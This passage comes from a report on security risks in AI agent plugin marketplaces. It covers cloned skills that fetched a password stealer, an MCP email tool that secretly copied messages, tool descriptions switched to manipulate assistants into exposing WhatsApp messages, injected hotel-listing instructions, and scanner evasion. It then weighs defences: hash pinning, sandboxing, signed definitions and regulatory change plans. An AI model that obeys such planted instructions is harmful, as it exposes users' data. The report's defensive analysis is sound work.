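The main skill files still described ordinary tasks. The harmful command was in the setup guide, which an agent would open only if it needed to install or start Paperclip. Several of the skills also directed agents to another skill that used the guide. A reviewer who read only the main files would have found no malicious command, even after 11 July.

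The altered skills stayed in the registry for 22 days and appeared repeatedly on its list of trending skills. Zenity found them when it ran a large batch of skills through its own analysis to prepare for a conference talk. Vercel, which runs skills.sh, and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, removed them less than 12 hours after Zenity reported them.

The same attacker was much less successful on PyPI, the main public index of Python packages. A package published there on 13 July contained a similar password stealer, and outside researchers identified it in under two hours. They caught a second package, published on 20 July, within an hour. This suggests that people were watching new Python packages more closely than changes to skills, though the comparison is not exact because the packages were malicious from the start and the skills became malicious later. The danger also continued after the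 packages were found, since PyPI recorded downloads of both until 26 July.

Zenity reported 1.7 million installs but does not know how many people lost data. It reached that total by adding up the counters of several skills, some of which showed nearly 300,000 installs each. If everyone had installed the whole family of skills, the total would represent roughly 300,000 installations of the set. The number of people could be lower still, because repeat installs count too. The total also includes installs from before 11 July, and an agent that never opened the setup guide may not have run the malware.

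TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* notes that after the skills were removed from the registry, people who had installed them still had to delete them from their computers by hand.

### An email tool that copied its users' messages

The postmark-mcp package let an AI assistant send messages through Postmark, a commercial email service. Postmark already had an official MCP server of that name on GitHub. Another developer copied its code and published it under the same name on npm, a public registry where developers can publish JavaScript packages without prior review.

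Koi found that the first 15 versions worked as expected. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that sent a blind copy of every outgoing email to an address the developer controlled. The messages could have included invoices and password resets.

The assistant had no sign that anything was wrong, because the tool sent the message as requested. The tool had changed in the same way as a hotel search that starts copying travellers' dates to a data broker, except that the tool's code was in a package anyone could download and read.

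The Postmark-MCP package seems to have turned malicious much sooner than Koi's account suggests. Koi describes a tool that users came to trust over months, but Cybersecurity Help's *First malicious MCP server discovered stealing emails via rogue Postmark-MCP package* dates the package to 15 September 2025 and the malicious version to two days later. The fifteen clean versions are not evidence of a long record, because a developer can publish that many in a weekend.

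Koi's estimate of the harm starts from 1,500 downloads a week. It assumes that a fifth of these were in active use, each by a different organisation, and that each of those 300 organisations sent 10 to 50 emails a day, for a daily total of 3,000 to 15,000. Koi admits that this is guesswork. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package*, from Thailand's national cybersecurity team, reports just over 1,643 downloads in total before the package disappeared. That is close to one week's downloads at Koi's rate, and some may have been of clean versions. Download counts also include downloads by automated systems and by people who try a tool once and abandon it.

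Koi's monitoring software detected the change by comparing the new version's behaviour with that of earlier ones. Koi sells this kind of monitoring and so benefits from publicity about the case, but anyone with a copy of the package could check the added line. Koi published its findings the same month, so npm offered the malicious version for at most two weeks. The developer deleted the package without answering Koi's questions, but copies already installed continued to send users' emails to the developer.

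Checking the developer's identity might not have prevented this, because according to Koi, the developer used a real name and had a history of legitimate projects. A store that checked whether the developer had the right to use Postmark's name would have been more likely to prevent it. Paubox reports that Postmark said it had no connection with the package.

### Four routes to a harmful change

A harmful change can reach users through a new package version, the developer's server or a linked page. The change may come from someone else who gets control of the developer's account. Rescanning the listed files can detect only some of these changes.

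| Route | Example | What a repeat scan of the listed files can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| New package version | postmark-mcp | The new code, if the scan covers the latest version |
| Changed server | Alexa skills whose developers replaced the back end | Nothing |
| Changed linked content | brand-landingpage | The link, but not the new content behind it |
| Compromised or sold account | Repositories altered with a stolen GitHub login | Any change to the files, but not the change of control |

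Attackers can combine these routes. The cloned Paperclip skills became dangerous when their files changed, so a new scan of the full folders after 11 July would have covered the harmful guide. But the guide fetched its program from the attacker's server, where the attacker could have replaced the program the next day without changing the skills again.

A scanner could also follow the links in a skill and examine the pages they lead to, but the attacker's server may detect the scanner and send it a harmless page, much as the server behind the deepfake apps chose what each user saw. A marketplace could instead reject skills that take installation steps from addresses their developers control, though this would also exclude honest developers who keep their manuals on their own websites.

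None of the three cases depended entirely on a changed back end. Such changes may not be rare, however, because outsiders have no copy of a server's code to study, whereas Koi and Zenity had copies of the altered files.

In the fourth route, an attacker exploits the reputation of an innocent developer. ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) describes a campaign in which, according to AIR, an attacker used a stolen GitHub access token to add malware to 20 repositories belonging to real developers. AIR counted 487 affected repositories in total, most of them copies of others. One malicious skill from the campaign was still on skills.sh in late November, with passes from three security audits. The malware was among the skills' own files, so the audits could have caught it.

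An attacker may not need to steal a login. CraftedSignal describes attackers taking over GitHub usernames to intercept downloads of skills listed under those names. The sale of a developer's account can be even harder to detect because the seller hands it over willingly, and the buyer can leave the files, web address and name unchanged for a while. To learn of a sale, a store would have to require developers to report changes of ownership, and a dishonest buyer could ignore the rule.

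### How long a change lasts between checks

A store can limit the damage by rechecking its tools at regular intervals. If it checks each tool every *T* days and a harmful change happens at a random time between two checks, the next check comes *T*/2 days later on average. Each check has a probability *d* of catching the change.

That check may miss the change. On average, it takes 1/*d* checks to catch it, so there are 1/*d* − 1 further checks after the first, each *T* days apart. The average time until the store catches the change is therefore

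*T*/2 + *T*(1/*d* − 1) = *T*(1/*d* − 1/2).

If the store checks a tool weekly and each check has a 50% chance of catching a harmful change, the store takes an average of 10.5 days, or 7 × (2 − 0.5), to catch it. If agents call the tool 10,000 times a day, they call the harmful version an average of 105,000 times in that period. The table gives the average number of days for other values.

| Time between checks | Every check catches it | Half catch it | One in ten catches it |
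|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.5 | 1.5 | 9.5 |
| 7 days | 3.5 | 10.5 | 66.5 |
| 30 days | 15 | 45 | 285 |

Frequent checks can partly make up for weak ones. Daily checks that each catch one change in ten find a change slightly sooner, on average, than weekly checks that each catch half. Some changes still go unnoticed for a long time. With the weekly checks, about one change in 16 gets past the first four checks and lasts at least three weeks.

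These figures hold only if the attacker doesn't know when the store will check. An attacker who makes the change just after a check gains half an interval, which raises the average from 10.5 to 14 days in the weekly example. An attacker can also restore the harmless version before the next check. If a change lasts only one day at a random point in the week, the chance that a check falls on that day and catches it is 0.5 × 1/7, or about 7%. The store could check at unpredictable times to make both tactics harder.

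The formula also assumes that each check has an independent chance of catching a harmful change. This is reasonable for a tester who tries different requests each time, but not for a program that applies the same rules to the same file. If such a program recognises half of all harmful changes, it will catch those at the first check and miss the rest however often it runs. With weekly checks, the changes it recognises last 3.5 days on average, but the others last until somebody finds them another way.

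Attackers can also find out which changes a scanner will miss. Three weeks before AIR published its report, the security company Trail of Bits got past ClawHub's detector, Cisco's scanner and all three scanners on skills.sh. It concluded that an attacker can keep adjusting a malicious skill until it passes, according to The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*. For such an attack, *d* may be close to zero. A scan of the listed files also cannot detect a change on the developer's server, so even hourly scans would not help with that kind of change.

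A store that distributes a tool's files can examine each new version before offering it to anyone. Scheduled checks matter most for servers and linked pages, which can change without the store receiving anything new to examine.

The number of calls measures harm better for some attacks than for others. Each message sent with the altered postmark-mcp gave the tool's author another email, so the damage grew with use. A program that steals passwords may do most of its damage the first time it runs. One version of the malware in the Paperclip case left a marker so that it would run only once in each folder. For that kind of attack, the number of computers that run the tool before the store catches it is a more useful measure.

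The formula also covers only the time until detection. Vercel and Microsoft took up to half a day more to remove the cloned skills, which would allow up to 5,000 more calls at a rate of 10,000 a day. Copies on users' own computers can keep running for much longer, as copies of postmark-mcp did after its developer deleted the package.

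## Pinning versions and limiting what tools can do

A store, or the application that runs an agent, can guard against later changes to a plugin without repeating the whole review. It can pin the plugin, so users get only the exact version reviewers approved. It can also confine the plugin by limiting what it can read, send or change while it runs. Pinning works well for files but poorly for remote servers, because users never receive a server's code. Confinement helps with both, but it cannot stop a tool from misusing access it needs for its job.

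### How a hash ties an approval to content

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, like those ClawHub computes for skills. The same file always gives the same hash, and designers of hash functions try to make it infeasible to find two different files that share one.

Suppose reviewers approve a file *F* and the store records its hash, *H*(*F*). When a user's software later receives a file *F′*, it calculates *H*(*F′*) for itself and installs the file only if

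*H*(*F′*) = *H*(*F*).

Users who had pinned an early version of postmark-mcp this way would not have received the version that copied their emails. They would also have missed any fixes in later versions until somebody approved a new hash.

A package's hash covers only its own files, but most packages depend on others, so developers keep a lock file that lists the exact version and hash of every package a program needs. Christian Schneider's *Why MCP security is different* points out that a locally installed server can change its tool descriptions only through an update, which gives users a chance to inspect the change, though few do.

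Pinning a tool definition takes more work. A definition in the Model Context Protocol specification can include a name, a description, input and output formats and annotations, but it has no field for a version number, hash or signature, so the application has to calculate and store a hash itself. It should hash each tool separately, because a hash of the whole list may raise a false alarm when a server lists the same tools in a different order. A server may also show different tools to users with different permissions, so reviewers might never have seen some of the tools that a customer gets. The application would therefore have to refuse any tool without an approved hash.

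Most developers manage source code with Git, which gives each saved snapshot of a project (a commit) a 40-character hash. Marketplaces for coding agents pin each plugin to the commit that reviewers examined (Constantin, 2026, *Plugin4Shell*). This should protect users when somebody takes over a developer's repository, because the new owner can add commits but cannot alter the approved one. AIR's *Plugin4Shell* reports that the company had earlier found 925 skills, affecting 134,000 agents, that could be hijacked through their repositories.

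| What the application pins | What a matching hash establishes | What can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Package | The files are those approved | Unpinned dependencies, and anything the program fetches as it runs |
| Tool definition | The model sees the approved description and input format | The server's code and its replies |
| Source-code commit | The source files are those approved | Linked pages, and outside services the code uses |

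### What a pinned definition leaves open

Like OpenAI's former lock, pinning a definition can't detect a change in the server's behavior that leaves the definition the same. The hash changes if the hotel search's description starts asking for a home address, but not if the server starts ranking hotels by commission.

A definition can also specify the format of a tool's replies. The hotel search's definition might require each result to contain a name, a price and a description, and the application could reject a reply in which the price isn't a number. But the description can be any text, including an instruction to forward the guest's emails.

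The server could send a hash of its own code with each reply, but a dishonest developer could make it send the approved hash while running different code. Some processors can produce signed evidence of which code they are running, which would be harder to fake. Even then, the approved code might read its hotel rankings from a database that the developer can edit.

Pinning definitions is still worthwhile, because attackers do change them. The US National Security Agency's guidance *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) describes a demonstration in which researchers connected a malicious MCP server to an assistant that also had access to WhatsApp. The server gave a harmless tool description at installation, then switched after its second use to one that manipulated the assistant into exposing the user's WhatsApp messages. An application that compared hashes would have detected the switch.

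But most alarms will have innocent causes. trackr.live's *Detecting MCP Rug Pulls When an Approved Tool Rewrites Its Own Description* gives the example of a routine update that rewords three descriptions and sets off an alarm for each. It advises sending changes that come with a new version number for ordinary re-approval and treating changes without one as urgent. This helps a security team set priorities, but an attacker can also change the version number. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway*, a specification for software that sits between agents and their tools, includes a similar comparison with a saved baseline and grades each change by severity.

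### What MCP requires when a tool changes

MCP lets a server change its tools at any time. The chapter on tools in its July 2026 version does not require an application to compare the new definitions with the old ones or to ask the user to approve the tools again.

The overview in the previous version of the Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2025) required applications to get the user's explicit agreement before calling any tool, though the maintainers conceded there that the protocol could not enforce this. The current chapter on tools recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call, and that applications show users the inputs before sending them. A user could spot a home address in the hotel search's city field only if the application paused to show it.

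An application often relies on a tool's annotations to decide whether to ask the user before running it. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) treats a tool without annotations as one that may make destructive changes and interact with the outside world, so a cautious application would ask first. A developer could avoid that check by falsely labeling the tool read-only, because most applications treat installation itself as a sign of trust, as the MCP maintainers wrote in March 2026.

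The NSA warns that a server that users have approved can often gain new abilities or access to more data without another approval. Maxim Zavodchik of the security company Akamai told SecurityWeek that critical security boundaries in the new version of MCP depend entirely on how developers implement them.

### Signed definitions and renewed approval

Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (2025), in *ETDI*, proposed adding the missing checks to MCP. Their Enhanced Tool Definition Interface would work as follows:

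1. The developer gives each definition a version number and a list of the permissions the tool needs, then signs it with a private cryptographic key.
2. The application checks the signature with the developer's public key and rejects the tool if the check fails.
3. The user approves the tool, and the application stores its version, permissions and hash.
4. The application repeats the comparison when it next receives the definition. If the version is new, or if the content has changed under the same version number, it asks the user again.

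Unlike the hash, the signature shows that the holder of a particular key issued the definition, which makes it hard for an impostor to copy a well-known tool. It does not show that the developer is honest. The developer of postmark-mcp could have signed the malicious version as easily as the earlier ones.

The proposal also lets a definition include a hash of the back end's API contract, which lists the requests the server accepts and the form of its replies. Bhatt and colleagues argue that this would make back-end changes visible, but it would reveal only changes to the contract. In their example, a tool called Daily Wallpaper gains server-side code that searches the user's documents for financial information and uploads them, while its version number stays the same. If the developer also left the contract unchanged, every hash would still match. Stopping that tool would require a limit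 on which files it could read.

Bhatt and colleagues built a prototype but published no measurements of how many attacks it stops, how much it slows an agent or whether users understand the questions. They acknowledge that the scheme needs wide adoption and that it could be hard to make repeated approvals usable. MCP has not adopted the scheme, and its July 2026 format for definitions has no place for a signature or a version. In May the NSA still described cryptographic signatures as something developers could add to the protocol.

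### When approval and content came apart

A pin protects users only if the software checks the right thing at the right moment. Two flaws in coding agents show how such checks can fail.

Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, lets a project include a shared file that lists MCP servers by name, with the command that starts each one. In 2025 the security company Check Point found that Cursor asked users to approve a new server but tied the approval to the server's name. A colleague or intruder who could edit the file could then replace a harmless command with a malicious one, and Cursor would run it without asking again. In July 2025, Cursor 1.3 fixed the flaw (CVE-2025-54136) by asking for approval again whenever the entry changes.

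In Plugin4Shell, which AIR disclosed in September 2026, marketplaces had pinned plugins to exact commits, but the agents requested the approved commit without checking that they had received it. Whoever controlled a plugin's repository could make the request return different code, which the agent would install without the user clicking anything and report as the pinned version.

The flaw affected Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI. The fix is to make the agent identify the code on the disk and stop if it doesn't match the pin. Anthropic added this check in Claude Code 2.1.179 and OpenAI added it in Codex 0.146.0. When Constantin reported on 21 September, Microsoft had not released a fix for Copilot, and Google did not plan one for Gemini CLI because it was retiring the product.

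AIR again had a product to sell, but the companies' fixes support its account of the problem. AIR is also right that marketplaces could not fully solve it, because the faulty step happened on the user's computer. Reviewers could examine a plugin carefully, record the correct hash and still not control what people installed.

### Limits on a running tool

Runtime confinement doesn't depend on knowing whether a tool has changed. The same limits apply to the approved version and to whatever replaces it.

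Narrow permissions are the most basic limit. The NSA describes how GitHub's MCP server could be given access to all of a user's code repositories, private and public. A malicious or compromised tool could then copy private material into a public repository. Limiting access to one repository would have prevented this. For tools that run on the user's own machine, the NSA recommends using the operating system's sandboxing features and denying each tool access to files and internal networks it doesn't need.

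An organisation can also restrict where tools send data. The NSA recommends a filtering proxy, a program that handles all outgoing connections and allows only those to approved destinations. A hotel search running on the user's computer could then contact only the hotel company. If the search runs on the hotel company's server, the proxy handles only the permitted connection to that server and cannot stop the company from later passing the traveller's dates to a data broker.

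Other limits depend on what has already happened in a session. The MCP maintainers discuss a proposal under which an application would note when the agent had read untrusted text. After that, it would either block any action that could send data out or ask the user before allowing it. A hostile instruction in a hotel's listing might still reach the model, but the agent could not forward the guest's emails without permission. Bhatt and colleagues similarly suggest a separate program that checks each call against written rules, including rules about the order in which tools may be called, but they warn that every check adds a delay.

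*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (Qu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that applications should hold each tool to its declared behaviour, a property it calls tool integrity. For example, a tool that claims to generate images should be unable to read the user's login keys or contact an undeclared address. Qu, Xu and colleagues assessed 11 existing defences on paper and found that none fully provides all four properties they consider necessary, one of which is tool integrity. One defence, CaMeL, strictly controls which calls an agent makes and what data it puts in them, but assumes that the tools themselves are honest. The paper argues for a goal and does not test a system that achieves it.

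Declared behaviour could be difficult to enforce even with good software, because someone has to turn each tool's description into rules precise enough for a computer to apply. A description such as "Find hotels by city, dates and number of guests" doesn't specify which network addresses the tool may contact or whether it may store past searches.

The postmark-mcp case shows how precise those rules would have to be. The tool needed to send email through Postmark, and the secret copies went through the same service, so a list of approved destinations would have allowed them. A confirmation prompt would have shown only the correct recipient, because the tool added the extra address after the agent made its call. To stop the copies, the application would have had to inspect each message as it left the tool and reject any recipient missing from the agent's call.

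The software that enforces the limits can also be faulty. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) collects 446 published security advisories about OpenClaw's own code, though the maintainers may since have fixed many of the flaws. Every part of such an agent runs with the user's full privileges, so a mistake in one part can expose everything. For example, a permission check that runs after a skill's set-up script is too late to stop the script.

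Zhang and colleagues wrote rules to help two code-analysis programs find flaws of this kind, then tested them on 217 advisories they had not used when writing the rules.

| Program | Known flaws found with standard rules | Known flaws found with the new rules |
|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | 21.7% | 66.8% |
| CodeQL | 13.8% | 75.1% |

The new rules still missed at least a quarter of the flaws. In an early trial on current code, they also produced so many doubtful warnings that people had to do substantial manual checking.

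### Why confirmation prompts wear out

People stop reading questions they see too often, so asking the user is an unreliable way to decide which actions are legitimate. A 2012 study of Android permissions by Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues found that only 17% of participants paid attention to permission requests when installing an app. The MCP maintainers report that developers of autonomous agents regard confirmations as friction and prefer sandboxes.

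Suppose an agent asks for approval 40 times a day and one request in 10,000 is harmful. The user would see a harmful request once every 250 days, on average. The application could instead ask only about the one call in 20 that spends money, sends a message or deletes something. If those calls included all the harmful ones, the user would still see a harmful request every 250 days on average, but would answer only two questions a day, and one in 500 would be harmful.

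The user also needs enough information to decide whether to approve a call. In March 2026, according to the MCP maintainers, no MCP application displayed a tool's annotations in its approval prompts. Even a detailed prompt can include only information the application has. "Search hotels in Seattle for two adults" describes the call accurately but doesn't tell the user what the server will do with the data.

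### Whether confinement can replace vetting

There is a good argument for spending less on review and more on confinement. Reviewers see a tool briefly and can miss things, whereas limits apply to every call, even after changes that reviewers could not have predicted. A phone's sandbox similarly contains an app that got past the store's review. The argument is nearly decisive for a tool that needs very little access. A unit converter with no access to files or the network can't steal anything, whoever wrote it, though it can still give wrong answers.

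The argument is weaker for tools that people give substantial access to. An email tool is useless if a permission system keeps messages from it, and the more access a tool needs to do its job, the more its developer can misuse without exceeding its permissions.

| Change to the hotel search | With a pinned definition | With limits while it runs |
|---|---|---|
| Description asks for a home address | Application refuses the change | Application could keep the address out of the call |
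| Server ranks hotels by commission | No protection | No protection |
| Server sells searches to a data broker | No protection | Less data to sell, if the application sends less |
| Hotel's listing tells the agent to forward emails | No protection | Application could block the email |

A tool can also do harm without taking any forbidden action. Qu and colleagues describe how irrelevant text can distort an agent's judgement. Let *J*(*q*, *d*) be the agent's decision when a user makes a request *q* and the agent reads data *d*. If somebody adds text *δ* that has no bearing on the right answer, a sound agent should decide as before:

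*J*(*q*, *d* ⊕ *δ*) = *J*(*q*, *d*).

Here ⊕ means adding the text to the data. A hotel could break this equality by adding "travel experts agree that this is the best hotel in Seattle" to its listing. The agent might then book a worse room, using only the tools and permissions the user intended.

Vetting can address some risks that confinement does not. Reviewers can judge whether a tool's purpose justifies the access it requests, which a sandbox cannot do. They can check the developer's identity and right to use a brand, test whether the results are accurate, and reject known malware before thousands of people install it. A store can also prohibit uses of data that software on the user's side cannot observe, such as selling search histories, and remove developers who get caught. Vetting does not prove how a server will behave next month, but it reduces the number of dishonest developers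 that the technical limits have to contain.

Limiting what a tool can do can also make review easier. If an application enforces a tool's list of permissions, reviewers can concentrate on the harm possible within that list. The store can let developers fix code without a new review and require one when the tool needs more access. If a hotel search tool began requesting access to the user's calendar, the application would block that access until a reviewer decided whether the tool needed it to find a room.

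## How medical devices, cars and EU product law treat changes

Product regulators have long had to decide which changes need a new approval. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, can approve some future changes along with the device. Under UN rules for vehicles, authorities audit how a carmaker manages software updates. EU law requires a new assessment when someone substantially modifies certain products. All three systems depend on a maker whom the authorities can identify and punish.

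### Approving a medical device's future changes

A device maker must generally apply to the FDA again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This is awkward for software built on machine learning, because its maker may want to retrain it repeatedly on new data. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains how a maker can submit a plan for such changes with the original application. The plan has three parts, which FDA kept when it reissued the guidance in August 2025:

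- The description of modifications lists the specific changes the maker intends to make and how the changed device should perform.
- The modification protocol sets out how the maker will develop, test and release each change, with pass marks fixed in advance.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the maker will control the risks.

The FDA reviews each change listed in the plan before it authorises the device. The maker can then carry out those changes without applying again if it follows the protocol and the results meet the pass marks. A significant change outside the plan probably needs a new application. The FDA recommends that the plan contain only a "limited number" of modifications (FDA Law Blog, *Small Change*, 2025).

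Caption Guidance, which the FDA authorised in February 2020, is an early example of a device with a change control plan for future modifications. The software shows a nurse or other health worker how to move an ultrasound probe to get usable pictures of the heart. The FDA highlighted the maker's use of such a plan in its 2021 action plan for AI software.

The FDA also limits gradual drift. Many makers bring a device to market by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an older one. If the older device has a change plan, a new applicant must compare its device with the version that existed before any changes under the plan. A changed version can be used for comparison only after the FDA has cleared it in a later application. OpenAI's daily scan of plugins has no such fixed baseline.

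The maker tests its own changes, so the FDA relies on the maker's internal quality controls. For the riskiest devices, the FDA must refuse a plan if it finds that those controls break its rules. If a maker departs from an authorised plan, its device generally becomes "adulterated" and "misbranded" in law, and the FDA can seek a seizure or an injunction.

### Auditing how a carmaker updates its software

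Under type approval, an authority tests a representative vehicle and the maker may then sell others of the same type. A later software update could change the braking or steering that the authority tested. UN Regulation No. 156 (2021) therefore also requires the authority to approve the maker's system for managing updates. The certificate for that system lasts at most three years. The authority may check the system at any time and withdraw the certificate if the maker no longer meets the requirements.

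The Vehicle Certification Agency, Britain's approval authority, describes the process as audit-based in *Cyber Security and Software Updating*. Manufacturers submit their management systems for assessment, and the agency interviews the people involved. It must also test a vehicle to confirm that the manufacturer does what its documents describe.

Before each update, the maker must work out whether it affects anything the authority approved, including whether it adds functions the vehicle lacked at approval and whether the old test results still cover the vehicle. The maker could release a fix to the music player after recording why it doesn't affect the approval. It would have to notify the authority about an update that changes how hard the car brakes, and the authority could either accept that the existing approval still holds or demand a new test report.

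The regulation also lets inspectors find out what software a car is running. A maker can assign an identification number to the software relevant to a particular approval, and must then keep a register of the versions and hashes that number covers. An inspector can read the number through the car's standard diagnostic port. If the maker doesn't store these numbers on the car, it must declare the software versions to the authority and make the versions readable instead. A skill marketplace could keep a similar register of files, but it has no equivalent way to read what software is running on a developer's server.

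Before an update runs, the carmaker must also be able to tell drivers the update's purpose and any changes to the vehicle's functions. A traveller using the hotel search gets no such notice when the server starts ranking hotels by commission.

An expired certificate doesn't cancel the approval of vehicle types already on the market. This makes sense for cars, since owners shouldn't lose the use of a vehicle because its maker failed an audit. A plugin store could be stricter with little disruption by refusing further updates, or suspending the plugin, until the developer passed another audit.

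### What EU law counts as a substantial modification

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Providers must assess these systems against the Act's requirements before putting them on the market, and for many uses they can do this without an outside body. A new assessment is required after a substantial modification, which is roughly a change that the provider did not foresee in the original assessment and that affects compliance, or one that alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that keep learning after release, the Act exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and documented, much as the FDA does.

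Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, gives the example of a retailer that buys software to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer then uses it to judge existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds analysis of video recordings. These changes are probably a substantial modification if the original assessment did not anticipate them. It is harder to classify a case where the retailer only lowers the score needed for the shortlist, using a setting the vendor provides, or where the vendor replaces the underlying language model with a newer one. Schnurr points out that the original assessment is the reference point, so providers have a strategic choice about how broadly to draw it.

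The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for most hardware and software products sold in the EU. Its test for a substantial modification is similar but has no general exemption for changes foreseen in advance. A modification is substantial if it affects compliance with the Act's essential security requirements or changes the purpose for which the maker assessed the product. Under the Act's recitals, an ordinary security fix is not substantial if it lowers risk and leaves the purpose unchanged. The recitals also say that adding a new input element to an application could be substantial, because the maker would have to check what people type into it. By that reasoning, adding a field to a tool definition could be a substantial modification even if the change looks minor.

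| | AI Act | Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|
| Main duties on changes fall on | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Manufacturers of products with digital elements |
| Main duties apply from | 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as recruitment software; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 11 December 2027 |
| Already in force | Other parts of the Act, including its bans | Reporting of exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents, since 11 September 2026 |

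The AI Act's dates reflect the Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026. The National Law Review reports that the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems would otherwise have applied from 2 August 2026. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) gives the two dates in that act's separate timetable, and Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) says that makers must now send their first report within 24 hours.

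The European Commission published guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act in July 2026. The guidance isn't binding, but Jones Day expects the authorities that enforce the Act to consult it. In *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance*, the Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, welcomed revisions that make routine security fixes less likely to create disproportionate compliance work. Plugin developers had a similar complaint about small fixes, which they waited weeks for OpenAI to approve.

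### Whether these laws cover a plugin or its store

The hotel search is probably outside the AI Act's high-risk rules. Travel search isn't among the listed high-risk uses, and a server that looks up rooms and prices may not count as an AI system. A plugin that ranked job applicants would be much more likely to fall under the rules, and its developer would probably be the provider under the Act.

The position is less clear when an agent puts an ordinary tool to a high-risk use. Schnurr explains that a company that turns a general assistant into a recruiting tool becomes the provider of a high-risk system, because it has changed the assistant's purpose. But an agent with access to a company's files might start comparing job candidates even though nobody deployed it for that. Schnurr considers the rule a poor fit for systems whose purpose emerges from their own behaviour. According to Arthur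 Cox's *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines High Risk AI Systems*, the Commission's draft guidelines cover agentic systems whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. They do not settle which of several developers would be responsible.

The AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and a company that supplies a tool for it to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. Suppliers of most free and open-source tools are exempt, so many agent skills and MCP servers may fall outside this requirement.

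Whether the Cyber Resilience Act covers a plugin depends largely on how the plugin reaches its user. A locally run MCP server that a company sells in Europe looks like a software product, and the company would be its manufacturer. A remote hotel search is less likely to count as a product on its own, because the user receives only a service. If the hotel company also sold an app that needed the same server to work, the server could count as part of the app. A skill made only of written instructions is harder to classify. Software that a hobbyist gives away outside any business is largely exempt.

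A store that supplies another developer's software may be a distributor under the Act. Distributors must check that the developer has provided the required marking and documents, and must stop supplying a product if they have reason to believe it doesn't comply. A store that only lists a server's address might not be supplying a product. Either way, the main duties stay with the developer unless the store sells the plugin under its own name or substantially modifies it.

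### A change plan for the hotel search

A plugin store could borrow the FDA's method without waiting for any of these laws to apply. An ordinary certificate covers one object *O* that passed certain tests. With a change plan, the store would also approve a list of changes *M* and a test *T*ₘ for each change *m*. The approval would then extend to the changed plugin *m*(*O*) if

*m* is in *M* and *m*(*O*) passes *T*ₘ.

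The list would have to be short, because each change that the developer can make or omit doubles the number of possible versions. Three such changes allow eight versions, and ten allow 1,024. Two changes that are safe separately may cause problems together, so the developer should test the whole plugin after each change, not only the part that changed.

For the hotel search, the division might look like this:

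| Change | Approved in advance? | What the developer would supply |
|---|---|---|
| New hotels, prices and availability | Yes | Nothing for each change |
| Security repair or faster code | Yes, if the purpose and data use stay the same | Test results and an entry in a log of releases |
| Optional field for children's ages | Yes, if the plan lists it | Old and new definitions, and tests of searches with and without the field |
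| Field for a home address | No | A reason the search needs it, who will receive it and how long they will keep it |
| Ranking by commission | No | The ranking rule and the notice travellers will see |
| Sharing searches with another company | No | The recipient's name, its purpose and a revised privacy policy |
| Tool that books and charges for rooms | No | Trial bookings, refunds and proof that the user confirms the price |
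| New owner of the service | No | The new owner's identity and proof of control over the server |

The pass marks could be specific. Suppose the developer had to run 300 varied searches after each change, and none returned a hotel in the wrong city. The store could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such searches would go wrong in this way, provided the 300 resembled real ones. To help with hostile listings, the plan could also require searches in which a hotel's own description contains an instruction for AI assistants.

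A plan like this would let OpenAI or Amazon approve the field for children's ages once and let it go live as soon as it passed. It would do less about hidden changes to the back end. For a tool that takes payments, the store could demand a register of releases with their hashes, as the UN does for cars, and the right to inspect the code. The register would make mistakes easier to trace, but a dishonest developer could falsify it.

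### Where the comparison with devices and cars fails

Device makers and carmakers have factories, employees and large investments to lose. Anyone can publish an npm package or a ClawHub skill within minutes and return under another name after a ban. The developer of postmark-mcp seems to have released new versions faster than any authority could have reviewed a change plan.

There are also far more agent skills than AI-enabled medical devices. The FDA's public list had more than 1,200 such devices in mid-2025, whereas ClawHub alone had 67,453 skills in May 2026. Reviewing a change plan for every ClawHub skill would take about 35 people a full working year, even at only one hour per plan.

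A store also can't easily copy legal penalties. It can remove a plugin or sue for breach of contract, but it can't seize a server. Incident reporting is easier to copy, because a store could require developers to report a break-in within 24 hours as a condition of listing. An honest developer whose account had been stolen might well comply, but someone who wrote a password stealer would not.

Even strong regulators can miss deliberate cheating. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million of its diesel cars contained software that could recognise an emissions test and reduce pollution during it. The company did this even though it was easy to identify and had a great deal to lose. Researchers at West Virginia University helped to expose the cheating by measuring emissions on the road. They could do this because they had access to the cars, whereas users of a remote plugin have no comparable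 access to its software.

Combinations of systems are difficult for regulators as well as for skill marketplaces. Schnurr imagines a hospital in which one AI system rates patients' surgical risk and others use that rating to advise on anaesthetics and set alarm thresholds. The first system's provider makes an improvement that its change plan allows. The ratings now mean something slightly different, and the alarms become less reliable although nobody has changed them. Regulation No. 156 requires carmakers to identify such dependencies, but a carmaker chooses the systems in its own car, whereas the hotel search's developer does not know which other plugins a traveller has installed.

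The comparison is therefore most useful for large directories of tools from known companies, such as Priceline's planned service on Alexa+. A change plan adds little in an open marketplace, where the main problem is developers who never meant to follow the rules.

### Continuing certification and liability for stores

Proposals to keep a certificate current differ in what would trigger a new check. Cheng and colleagues proposed one after any change to a skill, and Bhatt and colleagues after a change to a tool's signed definition or permissions. Borrowing from the car rules, a store could instead certify the developer's update process for a fixed period and audit it at unpredictable times.

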